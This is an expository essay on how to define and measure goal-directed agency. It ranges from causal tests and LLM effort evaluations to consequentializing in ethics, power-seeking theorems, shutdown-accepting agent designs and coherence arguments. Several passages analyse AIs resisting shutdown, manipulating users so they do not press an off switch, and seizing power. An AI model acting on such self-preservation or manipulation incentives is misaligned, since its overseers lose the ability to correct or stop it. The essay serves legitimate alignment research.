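In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Experimenters can test this without looking inside the system, but they have to change the effects of its actions, not just observe its behaviour.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

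0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four. Choosing left becomes the better option, and a mouse that wants the cheese will switch once it has learned about the change, for instance over repeated trials.

Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the mouse now gets the cheese half the time wherever it ends up. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such a procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and can learn about each change. The procedure can fail when these assumptions don't hold. For example, it treats a person and a robot who share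 a goal as a single agent.

The definition excludes objects that achieve something only by chance. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because the method uses only what a system actually does.

The twitching robot fails the test in the same way as the rock. Suppose we connect it to a switch so that each twitch drains its battery, then rewire the switch so that each twitch charges the battery. The robot twitches on the same schedule in both cases. Its indicator function still fits, but the effects of the twitches make no difference to whether it twitches.

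Suppose someone asks the truth-telling agent from earlier whether a lamp is on, and it answers "yes" or "no". If we tell it that the two words have swapped meanings, it swaps its answers, so it adapts to changes in what makes an answer true. If we tell it instead that a true answer will now lead to its shutdown, it answers as before. By this test, it therefore aims at truth and not at survival, provided we include the truth of the answer among our variables. If we record only which word it says and whether it is shut down, the agent looks as unresponsive as the rock.

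Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out what an agent values, the procedure will treat a means to it as the goal. In the mouse example, leaving out the cheese would make the mouse's position look like the goal.

They also consider a thermostat whose heater someone has replaced with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the policy usually no longer adapts when the effects of its actions change, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy.

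Two systems with the same behaviour and inner workings can still differ in whether they count as goal-directed if we include the process that created them. Suppose an engineer designed a robot to twitch because it amused visitors, and would have made it spin if they had preferred spinning. A second, identical robot twitches because someone assembled it at random. Only the first belongs to a larger system that adapts to the visitors' tastes. We can't discover that difference by watching the robots or taking them apart.

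How a system was made can also reveal an aim that its designers meant to exclude. To discourage a recommendation system from changing its users' views, engineers might reward it for the clicks that a model of each user's original opinions predicts, instead of for actual clicks. But if they built that model from past users' clicks, it may reflect how recommendations change people's opinions. If people's opinions had responded differently, the model would have been different, and so would the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the system influences people in a goal-directed way.

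### How hard language models try

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models but still lack an agreed vocabulary. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate AI agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition of "agent" and treat goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions to assess.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses the abilities it has when someone gives it a goal. Unlike MEG, this separates a lack of effort from a lack of ability. Their measure is

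(actual result − random result) / (best result with the agent's abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm. The model could average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, but it averages 16.5 cm. It achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over chance, so it scores 0.75. It would score 1 if it averaged 17 cm, even if perfect knowledge of the blocks would allow 17.5 cm, because the score is relative to how well the model can measure.

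In the experiments, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and measurements had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm for a single measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of 16. To find out what each model was capable of, the researchers separately asked it to estimate one block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations of the towers it would build if it estimated every block that well.

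Three other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model only had to name the best arrangement. In another, it had to build the towers despite random errors in 20% of its actions and occasional interruptions from irrelevant Wikipedia passages. The last combined building with measuring. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

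No model fully used its abilities on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, but did not, and then built a poor tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

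The score measured something other than ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement someone else had specified, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order by how many times they measured a single block. That suggests a fairly stable difference between the models, at least when they are stacking blocks. All eight are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

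The calculation assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small task. If the model in the example could average 17.3 cm but was careless when the researchers tested its measuring, its true score would be 1.5/2.3, or about 0.65, instead of 0.75. Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard the models pursued the goal in the prompt, as they acknowledge. A model that stops measuring early may instead be pursuing a goal its developers trained it to have, such as finishing quickly.

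The twitching robot can't measure or stack blocks, so its best possible result is the same as its actual one. If both equal the random result, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. A huge lookup table of good moves could score 1, because the measure doesn't depend on how the moves are produced.

### Looking for the goal inside a model

Arghal and colleagues examined both the behaviour and the inner workings of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked it to move through a grid to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and from completely open to full mazes. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

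They then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the runs with doors could easily have concluded that the model valued keys only as a means of reaching the goal.

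Next, they trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probes identified around 70% of the cells correctly and placed the goal and the agent, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. A model that heads for the wrong square may therefore be pursuing the right goal using an inaccurate internal map.

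We should be cautious about this explanation. The model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, with about 87% optimal on average. Arghal and colleagues could explain more of the moves by considering up to ten possible positions for the goal and the agent instead of one. But the more positions we allow, the easier it is to find one that makes a given move look sensible, just as every mouse looked goal-directed when we allowed enough utility functions.

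They also looked for plans in the model's activations. Using activations recorded just after the model finished reasoning, a probe predicted the model's next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Activations recorded before the reasoning began gave only 41.5% for the next move, but they gave better predictions of longer sequences than the later activations did. With them, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore represents something about its route several steps ahead, although the probe rarely recovers the whole route.

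A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. The chess machine, for example, makes forecasts but then chooses its moves alphabetically. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on systems to distinguish mechanisms that store a goal from those that only appear to. Arghal and colleagues tried a simple intervention of this kind by running the model on a second grid, with the goal or the agent in a different place, and copying activations from one run into the other. If the copied activations contain the goal that the model is pursuing, the model should change direction.

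Copying a single layer's activations at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect on the model's choices. Those choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so we would expect it to move differently whether or not it stores a goal in a particular place.

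## Whether a redescribed system counts as consequentialist

In AI alignment, a consequentialist agent is one that chooses actions for their effects. If an action's effects can include the fact that the agent performed it, every agent is consequentialist in this sense. Moral philosophers have argued since at least the 1990s about whether to count an act among its own effects, because doing so could turn every moral theory into a form of consequentialism.

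### Turning other moral theories into consequentialism

In ethics, a consequentialist holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Critics object that this could require a judge to convict an innocent man to avert a riot. The consequentialist can answer that a world where a judge convicts an innocent man is worse than one with a riot, so the judge should not convict him.

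Philosophers call this consequentializing. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, and Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, describe much the same method. Whatever features of an act the rival theory treats as morally relevant are counted as making the act's outcome better or worse. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad outcome. Portmore argues that this can be done for any plausible theory.

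The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical version that ranks the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. This is the indicator function again, except that it assigns 1 to whatever the theory permits instead of whatever the policy does. It also needs finely described outcomes. Many philosophers now count as part of an act's outcome everything that would be true if someone performed it, including the act itself.

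One of the encyclopedia's examples shows that the ranking may have to differ from person to person. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own, and according to common sense he should keep his promise. If every broken promise counts as −1, keeping his promise leads to −2 and breaking it leads to −1, so he should break it. To avoid this conclusion, consequentializers let each person have a separate ranking. Abe's might count his own broken promise as −3, so that keeping his promise, at −2, is better than breaking it.

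Rankings may have to depend on the time as well. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, considers a rule against lying even to prevent many future lies. A ranking fits this rule only if a person's lie now counts as far worse than other people's lies or her own later ones. The short-sighted truth-teller needed a utility function of this kind.

### Theories that no single ranking fits

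Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the recipe has limits. He describes a moral theory by what it permits in each possible choice, where a choice consists of a person and a finite list of worlds she could bring about. The theory is consequentialist if one ranking of worlds, the same for everybody, always puts exactly the permitted worlds at the top of the list. He proves that this holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

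- It permits the same worlds to anyone who faces the same list.
- It always permits at least one world on the list.
- If it permits world *x* and forbids world *y* when both are available, it never permits *y* while *x* is available.

A rule that tells Abe and Bert each to look after his own promises fails the condition about different people. A theory with absolute prohibitions fails another condition, because it permits nothing when someone can't avoid violating one of them. For the remaining condition, Brown invents a lenient utilitarianism that permits any world with at least 80% of the well-being in the best one available.

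| Total well-being in the available worlds | Minimum required | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 96 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

When 120 is available, the theory permits 100 and forbids 80, so a ranking would have to put 100 above 80. When 120 isn't available, the theory permits both 100 and 80, so a ranking would have to treat them as equal.

The proof relies on the same worlds appearing on different lists. Brown assumes that they can, but he admits that perhaps no two people ever face the same worlds, in which case the condition about different people would rule nothing out. The proof can fail for the lenient theory for a similar reason. If a world includes the options that someone turned down, the world worth 80 in the first row is not the one worth 80 in the second, and a ranking can place them differently. The same kind of redescription made Maurice's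 holiday preferences consistent.

Brown replies to moves like this that too many rankings would then fit, so the theory would no longer require people to maximise one thing, "the good". That is a serious problem for a philosopher who believes there is a single good. It matters much less for utility functions, since an observer can almost always find several that fit an agent's behaviour. Brown's result therefore gives consequentialism some content, but only if people describe outcomes coarsely enough for the same outcome to be available in more than one choice.

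### The same verdicts for different reasons

Brown uses an analogy to explain why a consequentialist copy of a Kantian theory doesn't make the original consequentialist, even if the two agree about every act. If you hire someone to paint your red house blue and he builds a blue replica instead, your house is still red.

He suggests the consequentializer could avoid the problem by defining "the good" as whatever people ought to maximise. A Kantian is then committed to a good, even if she has never thought of her theory in those terms. He compares this to chemists introducing "phlogiston" as a name for whatever burning releases. An observer does something similar when using "utility" to mean whatever an agent's behaviour maximises.

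Dreier later made the stronger claim that a theory and its consequentialist copy are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Schroeder objects that moral theories also explain why acts are right or wrong. A Kantian and a consequentialist may both condemn a lie, the Kantian because it fails to respect the person who hears it and the consequentialist because it makes the world worse.

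The encyclopedia illustrates why this difference matters with believers who hold that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills whatever produces the most happiness. They agree with utilitarians about every act. But if they became convinced that God wills people to torture children for fun, they would have to call such torture right, whereas utilitarians would not. As with Shah's two players of noughts and crosses, two systems that had always agreed diverge when circumstances change.

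Philosophers can also redescribe consequentialist theories as non-consequentialist ones. If we assume that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises happiness, utilitarianism becomes a version of Kantianism. We learn little about a theory from a label that we can attach to any theory by adding a suitable assumption.

Some philosophers consequentialize a theory only to apply decision theory to risky choices. Schroeder thinks this calls for caution. Suppose a theory forbids killing one person to save five, and each ordinary death subtracts 1 point. A killing could subtract 6 points or 1,000, since either number makes it wrong to kill one person to save five. Now take a rescue that is certain to save five people but has a 1% chance of killing a bystander. If a killing subtracts 6 points, the risk subtracts 0.06 and the rescue is right. If it subtracts 1,000, the risk subtracts 10, which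 outweighs the five lives saved, and the rescue is wrong. Both numbers fit the theory's verdicts about cases without risk, so to choose between them we have to know why the theory forbids killing.

Schroeder also finds that two of the arguments for consequentializing contradict each other. Portmore is attracted by the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, and wants to keep it without accepting all of utilitarianism. For Dreier, "the best outcome" means little more than the outcome we ought to choose. If Dreier is right, Portmore's idea is true by definition and can't be a reason to prefer consequentialism to any other moral theory.

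### Rival uses in alignment

Byrnes reserves "consequentialist" for preferences about the state of the world after an action is over. Wanting to hold a fork in one's left hand is a preference in the everyday sense, but it isn't about any later state. His most useful example compares an AI that wants people to end up in control with one that wants them to remain in control. The first might lock people somewhere safe, gather as much power as it could and hand it all over later. The second would have a reason not to, because people would lose control in the meantime.

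A commenter on Byrnes's essay about corrigible AI replied that preferences over whole histories are still preferences about what happens in the physical world, and called them the purest form of consequentialism. The commenter defined the term by starting with preferences over policies. Let *d*(π) be the history that results from using policy π. A utility function *u* over policies is consequentialist if

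*u*(π) = *v*(*d*(π))

for some utility function *v* over histories. In other words, the policy matters only through what happens when someone uses it. A programmer who wanted one particular number inside a neural network to be as large as possible, regardless of what the network did, would have a preference that fails this definition. The twitching robot's indicator function meets it, because it scores the actions that actually occur.

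The same commenter thought that "consequentialist" describes an optimisation process better than an agent. Imagine a robot whose code makes it wiggle its arm in every situation. The programmer chose that code partly for its effects, and perhaps partly because it was easy to read. The code doesn't compare possible actions, so it makes no sense to ask whether it compares them by their consequences. On this view, the programmer's choice was partly consequentialist, and the robot is neither consequentialist nor non-consequentialist.

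Byrnes answered that he was asking what an agent's search over plans selects for. The two then agreed more closely but still disagreed about short-sighted agents. The commenter puts short-term and long-term effects in one group and superficial features of a plan in another. Byrnes treats consequentialism as a matter of degree. An agent is more clearly consequentialist the further ahead its preferences reach, and an agent that cares only about its present act is not consequentialist at all. He said he tries to write "long-term consequentialist" when he means the clear cases.

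The dispute returned in 2025, when Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to expect very capable AI to care only about the distant future, at least by default. Byrnes had earlier cited Yudkowsky's advice to picture a paperclip maximiser as a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs lead to more paperclips later. Several readers thought Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky. One pointed out that Yudkowsky usually specifies what his characters care about, as he does for Robert and the hospital budget, and that rational people can spend money on a trip to a theme park. Another said Yudkowsky means preferences over whole histories, and suggested the name "farfuturepumping" for what Byrnes was describing.

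Byrnes wasn't convinced, but he added a caveat to his essay. The readers are right that Yudkowsky's examples don't require preferences about the distant future. But their reading lets an agent care about anything in a history, so the claim that it maximises utility is empty until somebody specifies what it cares about. Byrnes and the reader who mentioned Robert agreed on this.

One of these readers also raised a distinction that none of the definitions captures. An AI that wants only to avoid committing murder itself may build a successor that lacks that preference, but an AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to build a successor that wants the same. In moral philosophy, this is the distinction between theories that give each person their own aim and theories that give everyone the same one. Dreier had argued in 1993 that moral philosophers should pay more attention to it than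 to whether a theory is consequentialist. Byrnes replied that the personal kind of preference may carry over to successors too, because someone who builds a robot to murder you is still a bad friend.

### Instrumental convergence as a test

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of many different goals to favour the same means, such as staying in operation. This suggests comparing the rival uses by drawing a preference at random from each kind and checking whether the agent is more likely to prefer staying in operation than to prefer shutting down.

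The calculation builds on work by the AI researcher Alex Turner. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. Turner later extended the argument from rewards on states to utilities over histories.

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on and finish in room A, B or C. If each of the four end states has a random utility, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent prefers to stay on with probability 3/4. This doesn't require assuming much about how the utilities are drawn, because any four different numbers can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest number goes to one of the rooms.

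The utility could instead depend on what the agent does. After its first choice, the agent sends one more command, "A", "B" or "C", although nothing responds if it has shut down. Of the six possible action histories, three begin with shutdown and three with staying on. With random utilities, the best history is equally likely to begin with either choice, so the probability that staying on is best falls to 1/2.

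The differences are clearer in a longer run. Suppose the agent sends ten commands after its first choice, and each command moves the agent to the room named in the command if the agent is still on.

| What the utility depends on | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after staying on | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end state | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Everything the agent sees | 1 | 59,049 | 59,049/59,050 |
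| Everything the agent does | 59,049 | 59,049 | 1/2 |

Turner reached the same ordering. Instrumental convergence is moderate for utilities over end states, extremely strong for utilities over histories of observations, and absent for utilities over histories that include actions. He wrote that the best policies for random utilities of the last kind will tend to look like "random twitching".

Claims about preferences over histories can seem contradictory because they rest on different definitions of a history. The commenter who called such preferences the purest consequentialism cited Turner for the claim that they lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states. That is true if the histories contain only observations. Shah and Byrnes, who hold that preferences over histories are compatible with any behaviour, allow the histories to include actions, which removes the extra pressure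 to seek power.

The categories can also be converted into one another. Turner notes that showing the agent its last action at each step turns a history of actions into a history of observations. A critic of his theorems similarly pointed out that adding a log of past actions to the state can give every option the same number of end states. In a reversible world that the agent can observe completely, no log is necessary, because the exact state already reveals what the agent did. A random ranking of exact atomic arrangements in 2050 would then give the agent no general reason to stay switched on, even though it ranks distant states. A random ranking of coarser facts about 2050 could give it a strong reason to do so.

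### Measuring the degrees

We can use the same counting to quantify Byrnes's degrees. For example, suppose an agent on a long row of squares can move left, move right, stay still, or shut down permanently at each step. We count shutdown as a single end state, whichever square the agent is on.

Suppose the agent's utilities are drawn at random. If they depend only on whether it presses its off switch now, it prefers not to press with probability 1/2. If they depend on its state one step from now, it can be on any of three squares or switched off, so the probability that it prefers not to press is 3/4. If they depend on its state ten steps from now, it can reach 21 squares, and the probability rises to 21/22, or about 95%.

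The same method works for Byrnes's short-sighted agent whose preferences keep changing. On the row of squares, an agent that draws new random preferences about the next state at every step has a 3/4 chance of staying on each time, so its chance of still being on after ten steps is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%, compared with 95% for the agent with one fixed preference about the tenth step.

A chess experiment provides some evidence from outside such toy worlds. A commenter on Turner's work described a chess program that gave positions random scores. When versions of the program played each other, those that searched further ahead consistently beat those that didn't. This seems to be because a move that leaves more options leads to more random scores, so the highest score is more likely to be among them. For example, if one move leaves 30 possible next moves and another leaves 10, and we ignore the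 opponent's replies, there is a 3/4 probability that the first move leads to the highest of the 40 scores. Searching further ahead therefore favours moves that keep options open, which is also good chess strategy.

The test classifies kinds of preference and can mislead us about a single agent. A robot that maximises its number of twitches has a preference over histories of actions but still has an excellent reason to protect its battery. Drawing utilities at random also gives a lot of weight to preferences nobody would build into a machine. When a commenter asked what would happen if simpler utility functions counted for more, another commenter expected a similar but probably weaker result.

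Turner later called his work on histories correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because real policies aren't optimal and a reward function isn't a goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore studied decision-making that ranges from optimal to random. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk. These are good reasons not to read 3/4 or 95% as forecasts about real systems, but they weaken the comparison between kinds of preference less, because it depends only on the difference between the numbers.

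### Agents that accept shutdown

The choice of definition matters to anyone trying to build an agent that lets people switch it off. On Byrnes's definition, pure consequentialism is a bad starting point, because staying on helps an agent under most coarse rankings of distant states. He proposes also giving the agent other preferences, such as for people to remain in control. One critic worried that a good planner would look for plans that fool whatever part of the system recognises human control. Byrnes compared the agent he wants to a woman trying to save the rainforest, who would refuse a machine that only made her believe she had saved it. He accepted that her idea of saving the rainforest might still go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

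If preferences over histories count as consequentialist, the difficulty is instead that an AI that would obey its off switch can still have a reason to manipulate its user. Byrnes suggested a ranking in which the best history is one where the user doesn't press the switch, the next best is one where she presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is one where she presses it and the AI stays on. If these histories have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the user has a 50% chance of pressing the switch, an AI that will obey has an expected utility of 1.5. If it can talk her out of pressing the switch, its expected utility rises to 2.

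Making the two good histories equally valuable helps only if the switch always works. Suppose both are worth 1 and the switch works 90% of the time. The AI then expects 0.9 if the user presses the switch and 1 if she doesn't, so it still prefers that she not press it.

The commenter who had defended preferences over histories concluded that a designer really wants something else, which is for the AI to turn off *because* the user pressed the switch, and for it to be true that the AI would have turned off if she had pressed it. This is a preference about events that may never happen. If the user never presses the switch, a policy that would obey it and one that wouldn't produce the same history, so no utility function over actual histories can favour the obedient policy. If there is even a 1% chance that she will press it, the policies can differ in expected utility, but the AI again has an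 incentive to manipulate her. Byrnes replied that a ranking of histories could also penalise manipulation, or even depend on what the AI's own algorithm is trying to do.

If we read Yudkowsky as allowing preferences over any feature of a history, a consequentialist AI may or may not accept shutdown. The reader who defended this view most strongly accepted that a suitable utility function could exist, but insisted that Byrnes write it down, because it might be very complicated.

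The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents that don't rank shutdown against staying on. They would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where length is the time until shutdown. Such an agent might prefer making ten paperclips to making nine if it shuts down on Friday either way, but it would have no preference between any trajectory that ends on Friday and any that ends a month later.

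Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. This definition allows gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose the agent chooses at random between a short trajectory with 4 paperclips and a long one with 10. It still chooses at random if the long one has 11, although it always chooses 11 over 10 when both trajectories are long. No utility function can represent this, because the short trajectory would have to be worth the same as both long ones. Thornley compares the agent to someone who can't decide between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still can't when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint.

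Under some further conditions, he proves that such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Resist shutdown | 5% | 3 | 9 | 8.7 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 8.7 paperclips from resisting and only 7 from allowing it. Thornley's agent compares the two choices at each length, 4 with 3 and 10 with 9, so it allows shutdown. It behaves as if it were certain that nothing it did could change when shutdown comes. The argument requires that resisting reduce the number of paperclips at each length, even if only slightly. If resisting didn't change that number, the two choices would be equally good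 at each length.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can expose it to a money pump. An agent with a long trajectory worth 11 paperclips might swap it at random for the short trajectory, and then swap that at random for a long trajectory worth only 10. Thornley answers that the agent can plan to refuse the second swap and stick to the plan. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but he thinks this matters little as long as agents can do it.

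He suggests training such agents by giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length, and preventing them from remembering which lengths they chose before. The agents then do best by choosing lengths at random. Thornley and his co-authors report that this worked well with simple reinforcement learning agents.

Whether the resulting agent is consequentialist depends on which later effects we ask about. For any given length of operation, it may care how many paperclips exist at the end, which gives it a reason to collect wire and money but not to delay its own shutdown. It can therefore count as consequentialist about gathering resources but not about staying in operation, although these two kinds of behaviour usually go together.

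We can also redescribe Thornley's agent as an ordinary maximiser with complete preferences. If each history includes the random draw behind each choice, an indicator function over histories fits everything the agent does. Under that description, the agent has a utility for every trajectory, short or long, but it still won't give up a paperclip to resist shutdown.

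## What the result does to arguments that capable AI will pursue goals

We can describe both Thornley's agent, which accepts shutdown, and a paperclip maximiser that resists it as maximising expected utility. We therefore can't use that description to predict which of the two a future AI system will resemble. Yet one well-known argument that advanced AI will be dangerous seems to rely on little more than that description. It uses coherence arguments to conclude that a very intelligent machine will pursue goals.

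### The step that fails

In a comment on AI Impacts' essay about the twitching robot, Shah set out the argument as he had usually heard it:

1. People will build superintelligent agents.
2. A superintelligent agent will follow principles of rationality, so it will satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
3. We can therefore model it as maximising expected utility.
4. It will therefore pursue the instrumental goals that suit almost any purpose, such as staying in operation, and kill us all.

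The usual argument for step 2 is that an agent that violates the axioms will follow dominated strategies. If people could spot such a mistake in a machine much more intelligent than they are, the machine could spot it too, and would correct it unless correcting it would leave the machine worse off than the mistake does. So the machine will at least look coherent to people.

Shah's result shows that step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Step 3 is true of every policy, because an indicator function fits any policy, but step 4 is false of many, including the twitching robot's. To reach step 4, we also need to know that the machine ranks later states of the world by something fairly coarse, such as the number of paperclips in them, and the first three steps don't establish this.

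Shah later added that if the axioms were what made AI dangerous, they should make it just as dangerous in a world without chance, where the AI could predict everything exactly. But in that world the axioms require little more than transitivity, and transitivity alone doesn't imply that the AI will take over the world.

A related argument holds that even a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. Shah replied that this depends on the error. Suppose a function assigns 1 to every history we would approve of and 0 to all others, except that it also assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. An agent maximising this function can do nothing worse than let him stub his toe. An error about a general concept could be much worse, but a function built from such concepts already describes a goal. If such a function ignores whether people's experiences reflect reality,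 the agent might keep everyone in a pleasant illusion.

### What Shah does not claim

Shah thinks people probably will build AI systems with goals, and he doesn't claim that AI is safe. He regards his result as limiting the arguments people can give for expecting such systems. He wrote that someone who was 99% confident because of the theorem alone should become less confident, but he doubted that many people were in that position.

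He thought it reasonable, though not obvious, to assume that a superintelligent system would care about something. One of his examples was the expert system, a program that applies a large collection of rules about some subject. He saw no reason to rule out in advance that such programs could lead to general intelligence, and he wouldn't describe even a superintelligent one as caring about anything. He had similar doubts about GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. But he expected an agent that maximises an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because people can only write down fairly simple functions.

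Some of the disagreement arose because his original title used the word "imply", which can mean "make likely" in ordinary speech. Rob Bensinger suggested "entail" in a comment, and the essay's title now uses that word.

### Advice for agents that already have goals

Kosoy accepted Shah's mathematics but thought he was arguing against a claim Yudkowsky had never made. In her reading, coherence arguments assume that an agent has goals and conclude that expected utility is the right way to model it.

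*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* supports this reading. Yudkowsky writes that his reasoning doesn't determine whether anyone should prefer Berkeley to San Francisco. He also says there are at least six consistent ways to rank pizza toppings, and that a diner who adopts any of them will avoid paying to go in circles. The diner in this example already cares about pizza and pennies. Shah noted that one talk that seemed to make the stronger argument did mention that the AI's designers gave it "objects of concern", but he thought listeners could easily miss that this was an assumption.

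If Kosoy is right, Shah's result makes goals a premise of the argument instead of its conclusion, but doesn't refute the argument. Kosoy granted that the conclusion then adds little unless somebody restricts which utility functions count. She thought researchers should look for better starting assumptions.

Kosoy had a different reason for expecting AI systems with goals. To protect themselves from dangerous AI, people may need elaborate long-term plans for changing the physical world, and she considered producing such plans goal-directed almost by definition. Shah answered that Google Maps makes plans without trying to gain resources or keep itself running. Kosoy thought the example was irrelevant because Google Maps uses a map that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world. She argued that any sufficiently detailed model would imply that resources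 are useful.

That last step needs another premise. A system's model may include the fact that robots with more electricity get more done, but the system still needs a reason to want electricity. The chess machine that plays alphabetically also contains accurate forecasts and never uses them. Kosoy's stronger point was that if a system is asked how to achieve something difficult, its plan may well include gathering resources, and someone who follows a plan they can't understand is in effect an extension of the system.

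### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay, objected that Shah had treated a question about probability as one about logic. Any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, but some behaviours may still be more likely than others. Similarly, a fair coin and a two-headed coin can both land heads 20 times in a row, but the two-headed coin is about a million times more likely to do so.

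Her second objection is that coherence depends on what an agent really prefers and believes, not only on what it does. She compares two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy to sit there. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

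She also describes an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for classes he can't attend, and is $52 a year worse off than with the first membership. An observer could say that the bot wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the bot actually prefers both better memberships and saving money, and weighs the two inconsistently, then it has a reason to change itself, its designers have a reason to change it, and a more consistent rival may replace it.

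Grace guesses that such changes usually make agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent doesn't mind whether it buys or sells a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls. If it buys at 15 and sells at 10, it loses 5 blue balls each time. Grace expects this agent to settle on a single price, such as 12. She thinks it is much less likely to start wanting the exact sequence of trades it made.

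We can test this guess on the traveller who prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose and San Francisco to Berkeley. She can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences, and each reversal gives her a different favourite city. Coherence doesn't determine which preference she should reverse, but whichever she chooses, she will end up heading for one city and staying there, which supports Grace's guess. She could also become consistent by ceasing to care which city she is in, but that would make her less goal-directed. Grace's guess therefore depends on agents changing their preferences as little as they can.

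The pressure also doesn't apply in every case. An agent that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days is already coherent, so it has no internal reason to change. But its owner may have a reason to change it. If he would never give 13 blue balls for a red one, he won't want the agent to give 15 because it is Tuesday.

In the discussion that followed, Grace distinguished weakly having goals, which means having some drive towards something at least sometimes, from strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence could move an agent from weakly to strongly having goals, but he doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to weakly having goals. Grace then summarised the dispute on another page for AI Impacts, and Shah told her the summary looked good to him.

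Neither of them knew how strong the pressure is. Grace thought it probably doesn't affect agents that have no goals. She also pointed out that people remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. For example, many still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between lotteries.

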